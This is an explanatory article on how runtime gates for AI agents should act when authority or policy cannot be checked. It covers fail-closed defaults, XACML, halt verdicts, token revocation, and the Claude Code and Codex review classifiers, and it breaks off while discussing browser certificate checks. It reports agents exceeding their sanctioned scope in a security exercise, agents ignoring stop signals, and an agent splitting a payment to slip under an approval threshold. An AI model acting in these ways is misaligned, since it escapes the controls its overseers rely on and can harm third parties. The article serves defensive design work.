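# Stopping or Warning: What Controls on AI Agents Should Do When Authority or Policy Cannot Be Verified

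## What is the difference between stopping an AI agent's action and warning about it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, chooses and takes a series of actions to finish a task. Some actions move money, delete files or send messages to strangers, so the organisations that run agents put controls on these actions. *Halting enforcement* prevents an action from taking effect unless a check has succeeded. *Advisory enforcement* warns, asks or recommends, but does not block the action. The difference matters most when an action is due and nobody can establish whether it is allowed.

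In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define an agent as a system whose language model decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running. The same agent may therefore do the same task differently on different days. An auditor can read the steps of a conventional payment program beforehand, but an agent has no fixed sequence to read, so some of the checking has to happen while it works. An agent can also cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on their output (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026).

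An agent gets this reach from its tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these tools let it pursue goals with much less human oversight. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how the model uses them. The developer lists the available operations, the model writes a structured request for one of them, known as a *tool call*, and code separate from the model runs the operation and returns the result.

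A *gate* is a point that an action must pass through after the agent requests it and before it takes effect, where a control can stop it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a simple gate, a wrapper around each tool that intercepts the call, checks a list of preconditions (such as whether the required fields are present and whether the commitment needs confirmation), and then either runs the tool or diverts the request. The preconditions are part of the product's configuration, outside the model, so a persuasive email that misleads the model does not change the list. A company can put a gate in its own application to control the tools that run there, but that gate cannot intercept tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search.

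### A payment of $40,000

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers but requires the finance manager's approval for any payment above $10,000. The agent reads an invoice and writes a tool call to send $40,000. The gate must establish four things, and any of them can be *unverifiable*, meaning that the checks available when the action is due neither confirm nor refute it.

- *Authority* is permission for the action, traceable to a person or organisation entitled to give it. The invoice came in an email with the line "approved by finance", but the approval system holds no entry with a name on it.
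- *Policy* is the set of rules on which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions. The file that contains the $10,000 rule will not load.
- *Context* covers the facts about the surroundings on which a permission depends. The company keeps a test copy of its banking system for trying out software, and the label that distinguishes the copy from the live account is missing. In the test copy, a $40,000 transfer moves nothing.
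- *Parameters* are the details of the action, such as the amount and the recipient. The scanner cut off the supplier's account number, and the agent inferred it from an older invoice. The supplier may have changed banks since.

In each of these cases, the payment may be in order. The doubts need different people to resolve them. The finance manager can settle who approved the payment but probably doesn't know whether the account number is right, so somebody has to call the supplier to check.

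If the rule file loads and caps all transfers at $25,000, the gate forbids the payment. If the file does not load, the gate has an *undefined verdict*, meaning the check could not determine whether the payment is allowed or forbidden. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) uses separate names for these outcomes. DENY applies when the system has evaluated the authority for an action and found it false, and HALT applies when the system cannot evaluate the authority because a necessary fact is missing or too uncertain.

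The money stays in the account whether a payment is over the cap or unchecked, but waiting won't bring a payment under the cap, while an unchecked payment may become payable as soon as an engineer restores the file. If the system has recorded the unchecked payment as "refused", a supplier with a legitimate bill goes unpaid for no reason. Fernandez considers it incorrect to treat missing information as a denial.

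Many gates can only allow or block an action, though, and their designers have to decide in advance which will happen when a check breaks. A gate *fails closed* if it blocks the action when the check fails or gives no result, and *fails open* if it lets the action through. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a gate between agents and the systems they act on, fails closed. It denies the action if there is a malfunction, a missing policy or a timeout, although it can also defer a decision.

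### The same payment under three controls

In the case of the inferred account number, halting enforcement means that the gate intercepts the tool call and the bank receives nothing unless someone confirms the number. At least until the invoice is due, stopping leaves the company in a *safe state*, in which the stopped system can wait without causing harm.

Under advisory enforcement, the same check produces a warning, which may appear on an accounts clerk's screen or go back to the agent as text. The payment can still run, so stopping it depends on someone noticing the warning and acting in time. A weaker arrangement, *monitoring-only governance*, records and reviews actions but cannot prevent them. The $40,000 goes out at once, and an auditor reads the entry on Friday. The auditor can ask the bank for the money back, but it is too late to stop the payment.

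A control that prompts a person with a question may stop the action or only warn about it, depending on what happens when nobody answers. If the clerk who should answer is at lunch, a control that stops the action holds the payment until the clerk responds, while a control with even the most alarming wording is only a warning if the payment goes through after sixty seconds.

Written instructions to the agent are advisory too. A line such as "never pay more than $10,000 without approval" makes a violation less likely, but nothing prevents the payment if the model writes the call anyway, as Kaptein and colleagues note. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, also concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot change or bypass. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents obeyed a stop signal on their own in 23% of 120 trials, while a program wrapped around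 them halted all 120.

Software outside AI already offers these controls side by side. Under the *Validating Admission Policy* of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, an administrator writes a rule (say, that no program may run in more than five copies) and separately chooses what happens when a request breaks it. Deny rejects the request, Warn reports the violation to the sender, and Audit adds it to a log. Sentinel, a rule-checking system from the software company HashiCorp, also separates rules from consequences. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes an advisory level, where a failed check leads only to a warning or a log entry, and a "hard mandatory" level, where the only way around a failed check is to remove the rule. At the "soft mandatory" level between them, the action stops unless someone explicitly overrides the check, and that person cannot later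 deny having done so. By the definitions used here, soft mandatory is still halting enforcement, even though a person can override it.

So whether the $10,000 rule stops the payment depends on the consequence someone attaches to it, not on its wording. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes payments above a threshold in its "hard" rules, which block an action or escalate it to a person. Its "soft" rules produce advisory signals, which the system may combine with other evidence before allowing or escalating an action.

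A control needs a separate setting for what happens when the check itself breaks. In Kubernetes, an administrator can choose "Ignore", which lets a request continue when the rule produces an error, or "Fail", the default, which treats the error as a violation. But a violation triggers only the consequence the administrator has attached to the rule, so a rule set to "Fail" and "Warn" issues a warning and lets the request continue. If the payment gate worked this way, a company could choose "Fail" for an unreadable rule file and still send the $40,000.

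### Why security engineers stop by default

HashiCorp makes advisory the default level in Sentinel, so a failed check does not block anything unless someone chooses another level. This is in tension with *fail-safe defaults*, a design principle that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. They credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, a system starts by giving no one access and identifies the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder rejected the alternative of starting with open access and identifying what to refuse.

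Their first reason was that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, and it is safer to deny access to whatever they overlooked. The second was that a mechanism built on permission tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly, while one built on exclusion tends to fail by allowing. If the company keeps a list of approved suppliers and a clerk forgets to add a real one, the payment fails, the supplier calls, and the clerk corrects the list. If the company instead keeps a list of known fraudulent accounts and the clerk forgets one, the payment succeeds, and nothing in the ordinary course of work reveals the error.

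The argument depends on refusal being safe. Refusing a request to read a file usually is, though even Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a security violation when an intruder prevents authorised people from using a system. Refusal can also harm people, as when a supplier goes unpaid.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the principle to agents by requiring a positive result from every applicable layer of control before an action can proceed. In the invoice example, a lack of objection from finance would not be enough to release the money. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access checked, and were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier result. That caution applies to *stale authority*, permission that was valid when checked but no longer holds when the action runs. Fernandez gives the example of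 a transfer that passes its checks, but the recipient's account is flagged for fraud before the money moves.

The 1975 tutorial also discussed recording. A thief can break into a flimsy filing cabinet despite its unbreakable padlock, but the owner can see from the damage that there was a theft. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this idea was harder to apply to computers, because a clever intruder can erase the traces.

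### Observing an action and enforcing on it

Researchers who study how to check programs as they run have defined this division more exactly. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, describes a passive monitor that receives events from a program and flags violations without changing anything. An *enforcer* wraps around the program and counters incorrect behaviour before it happens, by suppressing an action or inserting one. An intermediate type lets the violation occur and then tries to limit the consequences. A payment system does this when it spots a suspicious transfer after the event and freezes the agent's remaining payments, which may prevent the loss of another $40,000.

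Whether a control can stop an action or only warn about it depends on when it evaluates the action. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish evaluating a proposed action before it runs, which can prevent a violation, from evaluating a completed one, which can only detect it. By this distinction, an alert one second after the transfer is detection, just as an annual audit is. Some companies can only detect violations because they use an outside agent service that supplies logs but no way to intercept actions. Interception also works only if all of the agent's actions pass through the point where they are checked. An agent that can write and run code might bypass that point by contacting the bank's systems directly, which Kaptein and colleagues leave as an open problem.

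Cassar reports two standard requirements for an enforcer. It must be *sound*, meaning it always enforces the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it does not interfere with a well-behaved program. In payments, an unsound gate produces a *miss*, where an unauthorised action gets through, and a gate that lacks transparency produces a *false block*, where it stops an authorised action.

These requirements conflict when a payment cannot be verified. The gate cannot determine in time whether the $40,000 payment has proper authority behind it. Stopping the payment risks a false block, and releasing it risks a miss. Improving the gate's design cannot remove that choice while the information is missing, so whoever chooses between halting and advisory enforcement is also choosing which error to risk.

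### Whether an approval could have prevented anything

A company may send actions that its fixed rules do not settle to a *reviewer*, a person or AI model that judges them. The log may not show whether the review came before the action. Suppose a payment leaves the bank at 10:00 and the finance manager presses "approve" at 10:05. A log that records only whether a review took place will contain a payment and an approval, just as it would if the manager had released the money.

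In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) proposes giving each approval one of four labels to show how far it was enforceable. This is part of a larger scheme in which every important action carries a certificate recording what the agent did, under whose authority and on what evidence.

| Label | Meaning | The $40,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The governance system, or a control attached to it, can pause the action before it has effects | The money waits for the finance manager |
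| Delegated runtime control | A different control, closer to the execution, enforced the decision, and the governance system keeps the certificate | A gate in the payment software held the money, and the company's central system files the proof |
| Runtime controlled | The action ran to completion with no hard review gate in front of it | The agent platform sent the money under its own control |
| Observe only | The evidence arrived after the action had run, or after the agent had abandoned it | The central system learns of the payment from an imported log |

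The manager's 10:05 click would not qualify as a "pre-execution gate", and an auditor would see that without reconstructing the timing. The available label depends largely on how the governance software connects to the agent. Wang rates interception as strong where the control sits inside the agent's own software or on a hook that fires before each tool call, and as weak where the control only receives results afterwards. The labels describe the power to stop an action, not the judgement used, so a manager who could have stopped the payment may still have approved it without opening the invoice.

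Wang also tested whether the labels affect decisions by replaying 24 scenarios on four types of agent platform, for a total of 96 runs. The system had to sort each run into allow, simulate first, require approval or block. With the full scheme, it matched the intended answer every time. When it ignored whether an approval could be enforced, accuracy fell to 91.7% (88 runs), and the share of runs sent to a reviewer rose from 29.2% to 37.5%. This is weak evidence for the labels because the benchmark was developed alongside the system, Wang has withheld the scenarios and thresholds, and 24 scenarios replayed four times are not 96 independent tests. The 10:05 problem is a stronger argument for the labels, and it can be demonstrated without a benchmark.

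## How should a gate decide when its checks give no answer?

A gate can release an action or hold it, and designers often give the check behind the gate two matching verdicts, "allowed" and "forbidden". When the check reaches no answer, the gate still has to record one of them. Suppose it blocks the $40,000 payment and logs "forbidden". That entry looks the same whether the payment exceeded a transfer cap, the rule file failed to load, or nobody had written a rule about foreign suppliers. An engineer could repair the file and a manager could write the missing rule, but the entry doesn't show that either fix is needed. If the gate releases the payment and logs "allowed", the log records a permission that no one gave.

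### The four results in XACML

Access-control engineers worked on this problem well before language models ran tools. XACML is a language for writing rules about who may use what, and the standards consortium OASIS published version 3.0 in 2013. In an XACML system, a *decision point* evaluates the rules and returns one of four results instead of two. An *enforcement point*, which does the job of the gate, requests the decision and acts on it.

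NotApplicable means that no policy matched the request. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not decide, for instance because a fact was missing or a policy contained invalid syntax. In both cases, what happens to the action depends on the gate's *bias*. A deny-biased gate releases an action only on a Permit, and a permit-biased gate blocks an action only on a Deny.

| Result | The $40,000 payment | Deny-biased gate | Permit-biased gate |
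|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The finance manager's approval is on file and the amount is within the cap | Releases it | Releases it |
| Deny | The amount is over the cap | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| NotApplicable | No rule covers foreign suppliers | Blocks it | Releases it |
| Indeterminate | The rule file will not load | Blocks it | Releases it |

In XACML, a gate's bias determines whether it fails closed or fails open. The OASIS standard also describes a "base" gate but does not define how it should respond to NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so two base gates can treat the same unanswered check in opposite ways and both conform.

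XACML rules can attach an *obligation* to a decision, meaning a task that the gate must carry out, such as emailing the security team. A gate may release an action only if it can carry out the attached obligations. That condition is sensible for approvals, but OASIS also applies it to denials, so a permit-biased gate may deny an action only if it can carry out the denial's obligations. Read literally, this rule would make the gate release a forbidden payment if the denial required an email and the gate's email was down.

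OASIS recommends writing policies so that a request no rule matches gets a Deny. Many web servers instead treat NotApplicable, the result when no rule matches, as permission. This is dangerous because the same web address can be written in several ways, for example with percent codes in place of letters or with "/../" in the path. If a rule forbids one spelling and the request uses another, the rule doesn't match and the request goes through. OASIS thinks treating NotApplicable as permission may be safe in a closed environment, where every application uses the syntax the rules expect. AI agents don't fit that condition well, because they compose each request afresh.

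### How a missing fact can turn into a Permit

A gate's default for uncertain cases only helps if the gate can detect the uncertainty. Suppose the company has one rule that permits approved payments within the cap and another that denies payments to any account with a fraud flag. The service that supplies the flags is down, so the request arrives without a flag.

XACML handles this with a setting called MustBePresent, which the rule's author chooses for each fact. If it is true, the missing flag produces Indeterminate. If it is false, which OASIS gives as the default, the lookup returns an empty collection. A match against an empty collection counts as false, so the fraud rule does not apply. Only the permitting rule is left, so the decision point returns Permit and even a deny-biased gate sends the money. A company can therefore configure its gate to fail closed while a rule behind it fails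 open, and the gate's settings would not show this.

When a rule produces Indeterminate, XACML records which answers the rule could have given. A broken fraud rule gets the label Indeterminate{D}, because it could have denied the payment but never permitted it. A broken permitting rule gets {P}, and a policy that could have either permitted or denied the payment gets {DP}. The labels help when the system combines several rules. Under the deny-overrides method, a single Deny is enough to deny the request, so a payment over the cap is denied even if another rule broke. However, the decision point drops the labels before it replies, so the gate receives a plain Indeterminate whether the failed rule was a prohibition or a permission.

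An Indeterminate reply may carry a "missing-attribute" status and a list of the facts that the decision point needs, and the gate may look them up and resubmit the request. The decision point must not list facts that the original request already supplied, so the exchange has to end in a Permit, a Deny, or an Indeterminate with some other cause. The decision point may also withhold the list for security reasons, presumably because an intruder could use it to learn which facts to forge. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that extends XACML's model to other data formats, keeps the same four results.

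### Execute, deny or halt

In Fernandez's model for agents, the gate has no bias to choose. Every action has *dependencies*, the facts that determine whether there is authority for it. Authority is *constructible*, meaning the system can evaluate it, if the dependencies meet three conditions.

- They are *observable*. The system can see each fact, and its uncertainty about each one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no higher than a threshold.
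- They are *closed*, so that none of them rests on a further fact that is still unresolved. The finance manager's approval counts only if the manager still holds the post, so the system needs the staff record as well.
- They are *consistent*, which means they break none of the fixed rules about how the facts fit together. An approval given at three o'clock from a user account that closed at noon would break one.

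The gate then has exactly three outcomes:

- EXECUTE, if authority is constructible and evaluates to true
- DENY, if authority is constructible and evaluates to false
- HALT, if authority is not constructible

Fernandez works through three scenarios for a financial transaction that depends on the account's status, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. The threshold for uncertainty is 0.2. In one scenario, the account is active, the amount is within the limit, and the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.1. The facts are clear enough and the constraints hold, so the result is EXECUTE. In another, the system can observe all three facts, but the amount exceeds the limit, so the result is DENY. In the remaining one, the system can observe the risk indicator, but its uncertainty of 0.35 is above the threshold, so the result is HALT and the system starts a recovery loop to look for better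 information.

In a fourth case, the amount is over the limit and the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.35. Under Fernandez's definitions this is a HALT, because every dependency must be observable before the system evaluates any constraint, and the sample code runs its tests in the same order. The system would then look for more information about the risk, even though nothing it learned could bring the amount under the limit. XACML's deny-overrides method would return Deny at once. A designer could avoid the unnecessary search by first testing whether the known facts already prohibit the action.

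If the company raised the threshold to 0.4, the halted transaction would execute, provided it met the other constraints. Fernandez does not say who sets the threshold, or how a system arrives at a figure like 0.35. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt the company will tolerate when it sends money, which seems like a job for the finance department rather than the engineer who installs the gate.

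Fernandez also criticises systems that act under "acceptable risk", arguing that partial knowledge of a necessary fact leaves authority undefined "regardless of the magnitude of uncertainty". That is hard to reconcile with a model that executes at an uncertainty of 0.1 and halts at 0.35, since its threshold also allows some risk.

Fernandez's main proof about the model shows that no action runs unless its authority is constructible and valid when it runs. This follows almost directly from the design, which gives the gate no other route to execution. The proof does not show that the designer listed the right facts. If the list of dependencies leaves out recent changes to a supplier's bank details, the gate can send $40,000 to a closed account even though every condition is satisfied. Fernandez acknowledges that the proof does not guarantee that the authority model is correct or that the dependencies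 are complete.

Fernandez leaves empirical evaluation to future work. He expects the model to halt more often than systems that accept some risk, but he gives no rate, so a company could not use the paper to estimate how many legitimate payments would be delayed each week.

### What the third verdict is worth

At the moment of the action, the distinction between DENY and HALT prevents nothing that a plain block would not prevent.

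A halt should show what is missing, so that someone can supply it. Fernandez splits HALT into four codes: a required fact is not observable, a fact is visible but too uncertain, the system lacks a signal it needs to work out which facts are required, or circumstances have changed, so earlier authority needs recomputing. A clerk who reads "risk indicator too uncertain" knows what to ask the bank. Logging halts separately from denials also helps the people who maintain the gate. If a server failure stops 200 payments in a morning and the log lists them all as denials, the company may suspect the agent instead.

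XACML does more than Fernandez suggests by calling it binary. At a deny-biased gate, an Indeterminate result with the missing-attribute status prevents the action, can identify the missing attribute and permits another attempt. The difference is that XACML leaves the gate's bias to whoever builds it, while Fernandez's model never lets an action proceed on an undefined verdict.

A gate may need more than three verdicts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a formal study of when an AI system may rely on a message, gives every claim one of four statuses, depending on whether the available evidence justifies it, refutes it, does both or does neither. In the payment example, "neither" would mean that the approval system has no entry, and "both" that it holds an approval from the finance manager and a revocation from the manager's deputy. Fernandez's model halts in either case,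 though the remedies differ. A search may turn up a missing approval, but someone has to decide which of two conflicting entries stands.

Alglave and Cousot also give a test that needs no uncertainty score. The designer lists the states the world might be in, and the gate compares them with what it can observe. A gate is sound if it releases an action only when the action would be acceptable in *every* state that fits the observations. For example, the supplier may still use the account number that the agent inferred from an old invoice, or may have changed banks. The invoice is the same in both cases, so the gate must hold the payment until a phone call to the supplier rules one of them out.

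This test handles the fourth case better than Fernandez's definitions do. A payment over the limit exceeds it in every possible state, whatever the risk indicator would show, so the gate can refuse it and give the limit as the reason. Alglave and Cousot require a stated reason to hold in all the states that fit, as this one does. Their method still depends on someone's judgement, but about which states to list instead of where to set the threshold. If nobody thinks to include a change of banks, the gate releases the payment. Choosing which extra checks to add is also hard, because finding a small set that separates all the necessary states is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

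### What a gate can enforce by stopping things

All of these schemes hold the action when the answer is missing. Schneider proved a limit on this kind of control in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if it is about to break a rule can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where every step is allowed, and moves to a "file read" state at the first read. That state has no permitted move for a "send" step, so the monitor ends the program if it tries to send. A similar rule could stop an agent from reading a confidential contract and then emailing it to someone.

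This works because a program breaks a safety rule at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A *liveness property*, such as "every approved invoice eventually gets paid", has no such moment, because the payment could still arrive however long the supplier has waited. The monitor therefore never reaches a point where stopping the program would enforce the rule. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

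Gates for agents usually block one tool call and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the whole program. Schneider also considers monitors that replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one, and finds that they are not materially different from monitors that end the program.

Schneider's analysis gives a theoretical reason for failing closed. Ruling out additional behaviour can never violate a safety property, which is a rule that something must never happen, so a gate can block every payment it could not check without breaking such a rule. Schneider also pointed out that a stricter policy always enforces a weaker one, and that the strictest policy permits nothing. A gate that blocked every payment would miss no fraud, so a count of misses is of little use in judging a gate without a count of false blocks.

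Schneider showed that several monitors together enforce all of their rules, so a company can build a complicated policy out of simple ones. But an action must then pass every gate. If each of five gates in a row holds whatever it cannot check, one failed lookup is enough to hold a payment.

### Deadlines and held actions

Deadlines complicate the division between "never" and "eventually". "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is technically a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But Schneider noted that a monitor cannot enforce it, since halting a program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

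A rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can observe the failure, count the time and block any login that comes too soon. A rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request is not enforceable in this way. The monitor can detect that the time has run out, but blocking an action won't make the delivery happen. Similarly, a payment gate can enforce "no payments for three days after a fraud alert", but someone else has to be responsible for "pay every valid invoice within 30 days".

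*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can alter a program's actions as well as stop them can enforce more policies than one that can only stop them. Such monitors, called *edit automata*, can suppress or insert actions. They can also hold a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been accepted, then release them once the series turns out to be valid. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, which a monitor that can only stop actions cannot enforce. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding every action until the audit takes place. If the audit never comes, no action takes effect, and the rule is satisfied because the program has done nothing.

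This technique suits a payment system that prepares a batch of transfers and sends none until the paperwork for all of them is complete. It has limits, though. Ligatti et al. give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply for its next step. A monitor cannot simulate sending the email, because no reply would come. Delaying some actions also changes their meaning. And a monitor cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks, so it could request the finance manager's approval but could not supply a signature that only the manager can produce. Even these monitors cannot enforce some liveness rules, including the general rule that a program must eventually release every resource it opens.

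All of this theory assumes that the check gives an answer. Basin and colleagues require a checking procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects the action. When a real check times out, the theory does not determine what the gate should do, but it does show what each default risks. Blocking the action protects every "never" rule but may break a requirement to act. Releasing it keeps the work moving but may allow an action that a rule forbids.

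### What Claude Code, Codex and Kubernetes do

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In many sessions the review runs on a server. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it, which can happen because the response ends early, the results are unreadable or the check times out. If the server does not review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier instead.

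Claude Code also counts missing verdicts separately from rejections. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user. Ten consecutive server responses without a verdict can end the agent's turn, with an error message that auto mode is unavailable. When the classifier rejects an action, the user can approve a retry from a "Recently blocked" list. When the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action without notifying the user or adding it to the list, so a rejection may be easier for the user to overrule than a technical failure.

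The classifier's own rules handle missing facts case by case. If a command would delete a whole folder but identifies it only by a placeholder that the classifier cannot resolve, the classifier blocks the command until someone supplies the exact path, because a wrong guess could destroy someone's files. If the classifier cannot tell whether a code repository is public, it does not block an upload for that reason alone, because it still has the content to judge by its other rules.

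One of Claude Code's checks warns the agent instead of blocking it when the check can't run. The agent can hand part of a task to a helper agent, and a classifier reviews the helper's work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs commands inside a restricted area and needs approval to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option, documented in May 2026, that sends these approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. If the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The main agent must then find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells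 the main agent that a timeout alone is "not proof that the action is unsafe".

The difference between DENY and HALT matters here because the agent is still running and chooses its next step based on what it reads. It might abandon a legitimate task if it mistakes a timeout for a denial, or keep asking if it mistakes a denial for a timeout. Codex interrupts the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last fifty reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count, which, as worded, would include a timeout.

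Kubernetes lets the administrator choose. Besides the built-in rules described earlier, it supports *admission webhooks*, which Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines as callbacks that receive requests over HTTP, so the check can run on another machine, which may be slow or down. Each webhook has a failure policy with the same two settings, Fail and Ignore, and here Fail rejects the request outright. A timeout also triggers this policy, and Kubernetes encourages short timeouts, so the policy may apply to more requests than an administrator expects.

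Under the Fail setting, a broken checker can block every change it was meant to check, so some developers choose Ignore. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, is one example. In version 2.13, KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* gives Ignore as the default so that administrators can still create and update resources when the checker is unavailable. With this default, KEDA blocks invalid settings only while the checker is running, so anyone who needs every change checked has to switch to Fail.

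## What can be verified at the moment an agent acts?

In milliseconds, software can check a signature, an expiry time or an amount, but not whether the finance manager meant an approval to cover a particular supplier, or whether a system labelled "test" really is a test copy. When an action depends on what someone meant, or on whether a label is true, a gate can reach an undefined verdict even though every part of it works.

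### Why a valid login is not enough

An agent that calls a payment system presents a *credential*, such as a password or a digital token. *Authentication* checks the credential to establish who is making the request. *Authorisation* is the separate decision about whether the requester may take this particular action. If the company's agent has a login that can pay any supplier, the login is just as valid for a payment nobody requested. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that software should decide authorisation at every tool call, because the person who requested the task, the agent that chose the action and the program that holds the credential may all be different.

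In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case of this kind from a security exercise in which its testers had deliberately given agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Across all the models tested, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports. The agents' access was already wider than their task, so they did not need to break out of the test environment. A gate that checked only whether they could use the internet would have let all 19 actions through.

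A permission can also become broader as it passes between programs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records both limits, but the software that issues the credential replaces them with a general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the credential correctly and would deliver any message to anyone.

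Zhou and Zhang rule this out by requiring that the policy allow every effect the controls allow. They write this as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, E gives the effects those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls allow an email to Bob but the policy does not, so the condition fails.

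### A permission for one payment

One way to keep the limits attached is to issue a permission that covers a single action. Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, sets out a detailed scheme. It is one inventor's working draft, submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and not an adopted standard. For the $40,000 payment, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment. Software records the details, including the agent, the tool, the amount, the recipient's account and an expiry time, and computes a *digest* of them, a short string that changes if any detail changes.
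2. A protected service, separate from the agent, checks the proposal against the rules and the manager's approval. If everything passes, it issues a signed permission containing the digest, the name of the gate that may accept it and a number that prevents reuse. Only the service can produce the signature, but the gate can verify it.
3. The agent's tool call reaches the gate together with the permission. A copy of the permission is useless for any other payment, whoever holds it.
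4. Immediately before the money moves, the gate computes the digest again from the actual tool call and compares the two. It also checks the signature, the expiry time, whether anyone has revoked the permission and whether the agent has already used it.
5. The gate marks the permission as used, either before it sends the money or in the same step.

If the agent changes the account number after the manager approves the payment, the digests differ and the payment does not go through. The signature shows only that the payment matches the approval, so if the number was already wrong when the manager approved it, every check passes and the money goes to the wrong account.

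The manager revokes the permission by notifying the service, which records the withdrawal where the gate checks for it. If a timeout, a missing cache entry or a network failure prevents that check, Das requires the gate to fail closed, which blocks the payment. A company that adopts the scheme therefore cannot pay its suppliers while the service is down.

### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

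Many systems issue a token with an expiry time, which the gate verifies offline to avoid contacting the issuer before every action. Suppose the issuer signs a token at 9:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and the finance manager revokes it at 9:01. The gate cannot detect the revocation offline, so it accepts the token until 10:00, and the agent can act on revoked authority for 59 minutes. During that time, the signature is genuine and the token has not expired, so the gate doesn't reach an undefined verdict or apply its default for uncertain cases.

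A live check with the issuer closes nearly all of that gap but adds a server that must respond before any payment can go out. Other arrangements fall in between.

| How the gate checks | Longest a revoked permission keeps working | If the issuer's server is down |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 60-minute token | Almost 60 minutes | Work continues until the token expires |
| Offline, 5-minute token | Almost 5 minutes | Work stops within 5 minutes, because the agent cannot renew |
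| Local list of revoked tokens, updated every 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | Work continues, but the list gets older |
| Live check before each payment | The moments between the check and the payment | The gate holds every payment, or sends it unchecked |

Even a live check leaves a short gap before the payment. Das narrows it by putting the last check at the point where the money leaves. Zhou and Zhang point out that after that, what revocation can prevent depends on how far the action has gone. Once the bank has the instruction, only the bank can cancel it, so revoking the agent's token doesn't stop the payment. If the connection then times out, the company doesn't know whether it has paid, and revoking the token only blocks a second attempt. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and treating the money as possibly spent until the bank confirms the outcome.

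A related problem arises when several agents share a limit. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent passes that permission to two helpers. Each helper stays within its own limit by buying one item, but the user ends up with two. A system can prevent this by reserving the item for one helper, provided that it checks and reserves in a single indivisible step. It can also avoid duplicates after a timeout by giving a request a fixed identifier, so that the seller recognises a repeat.

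After a timeout, a conventional program repeats its request unchanged, but an agent may change its plan. The agent might replace the $40,000 payment with five payments of $8,000, each with a new identifier and below the $10,000 threshold for the manager's approval. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of several actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

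### What browsers did when nobody answered

Web browsers are a long-running, real-world example of live checks that sometimes get no reply. A website proves its identity with a *certificate*, which links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the certificate and can revoke it if, for example, someone steals the key. Certificates used to last a year or more, so browsers checked with the authority, often through a protocol called OCSP, whether it had revoked a certificate.

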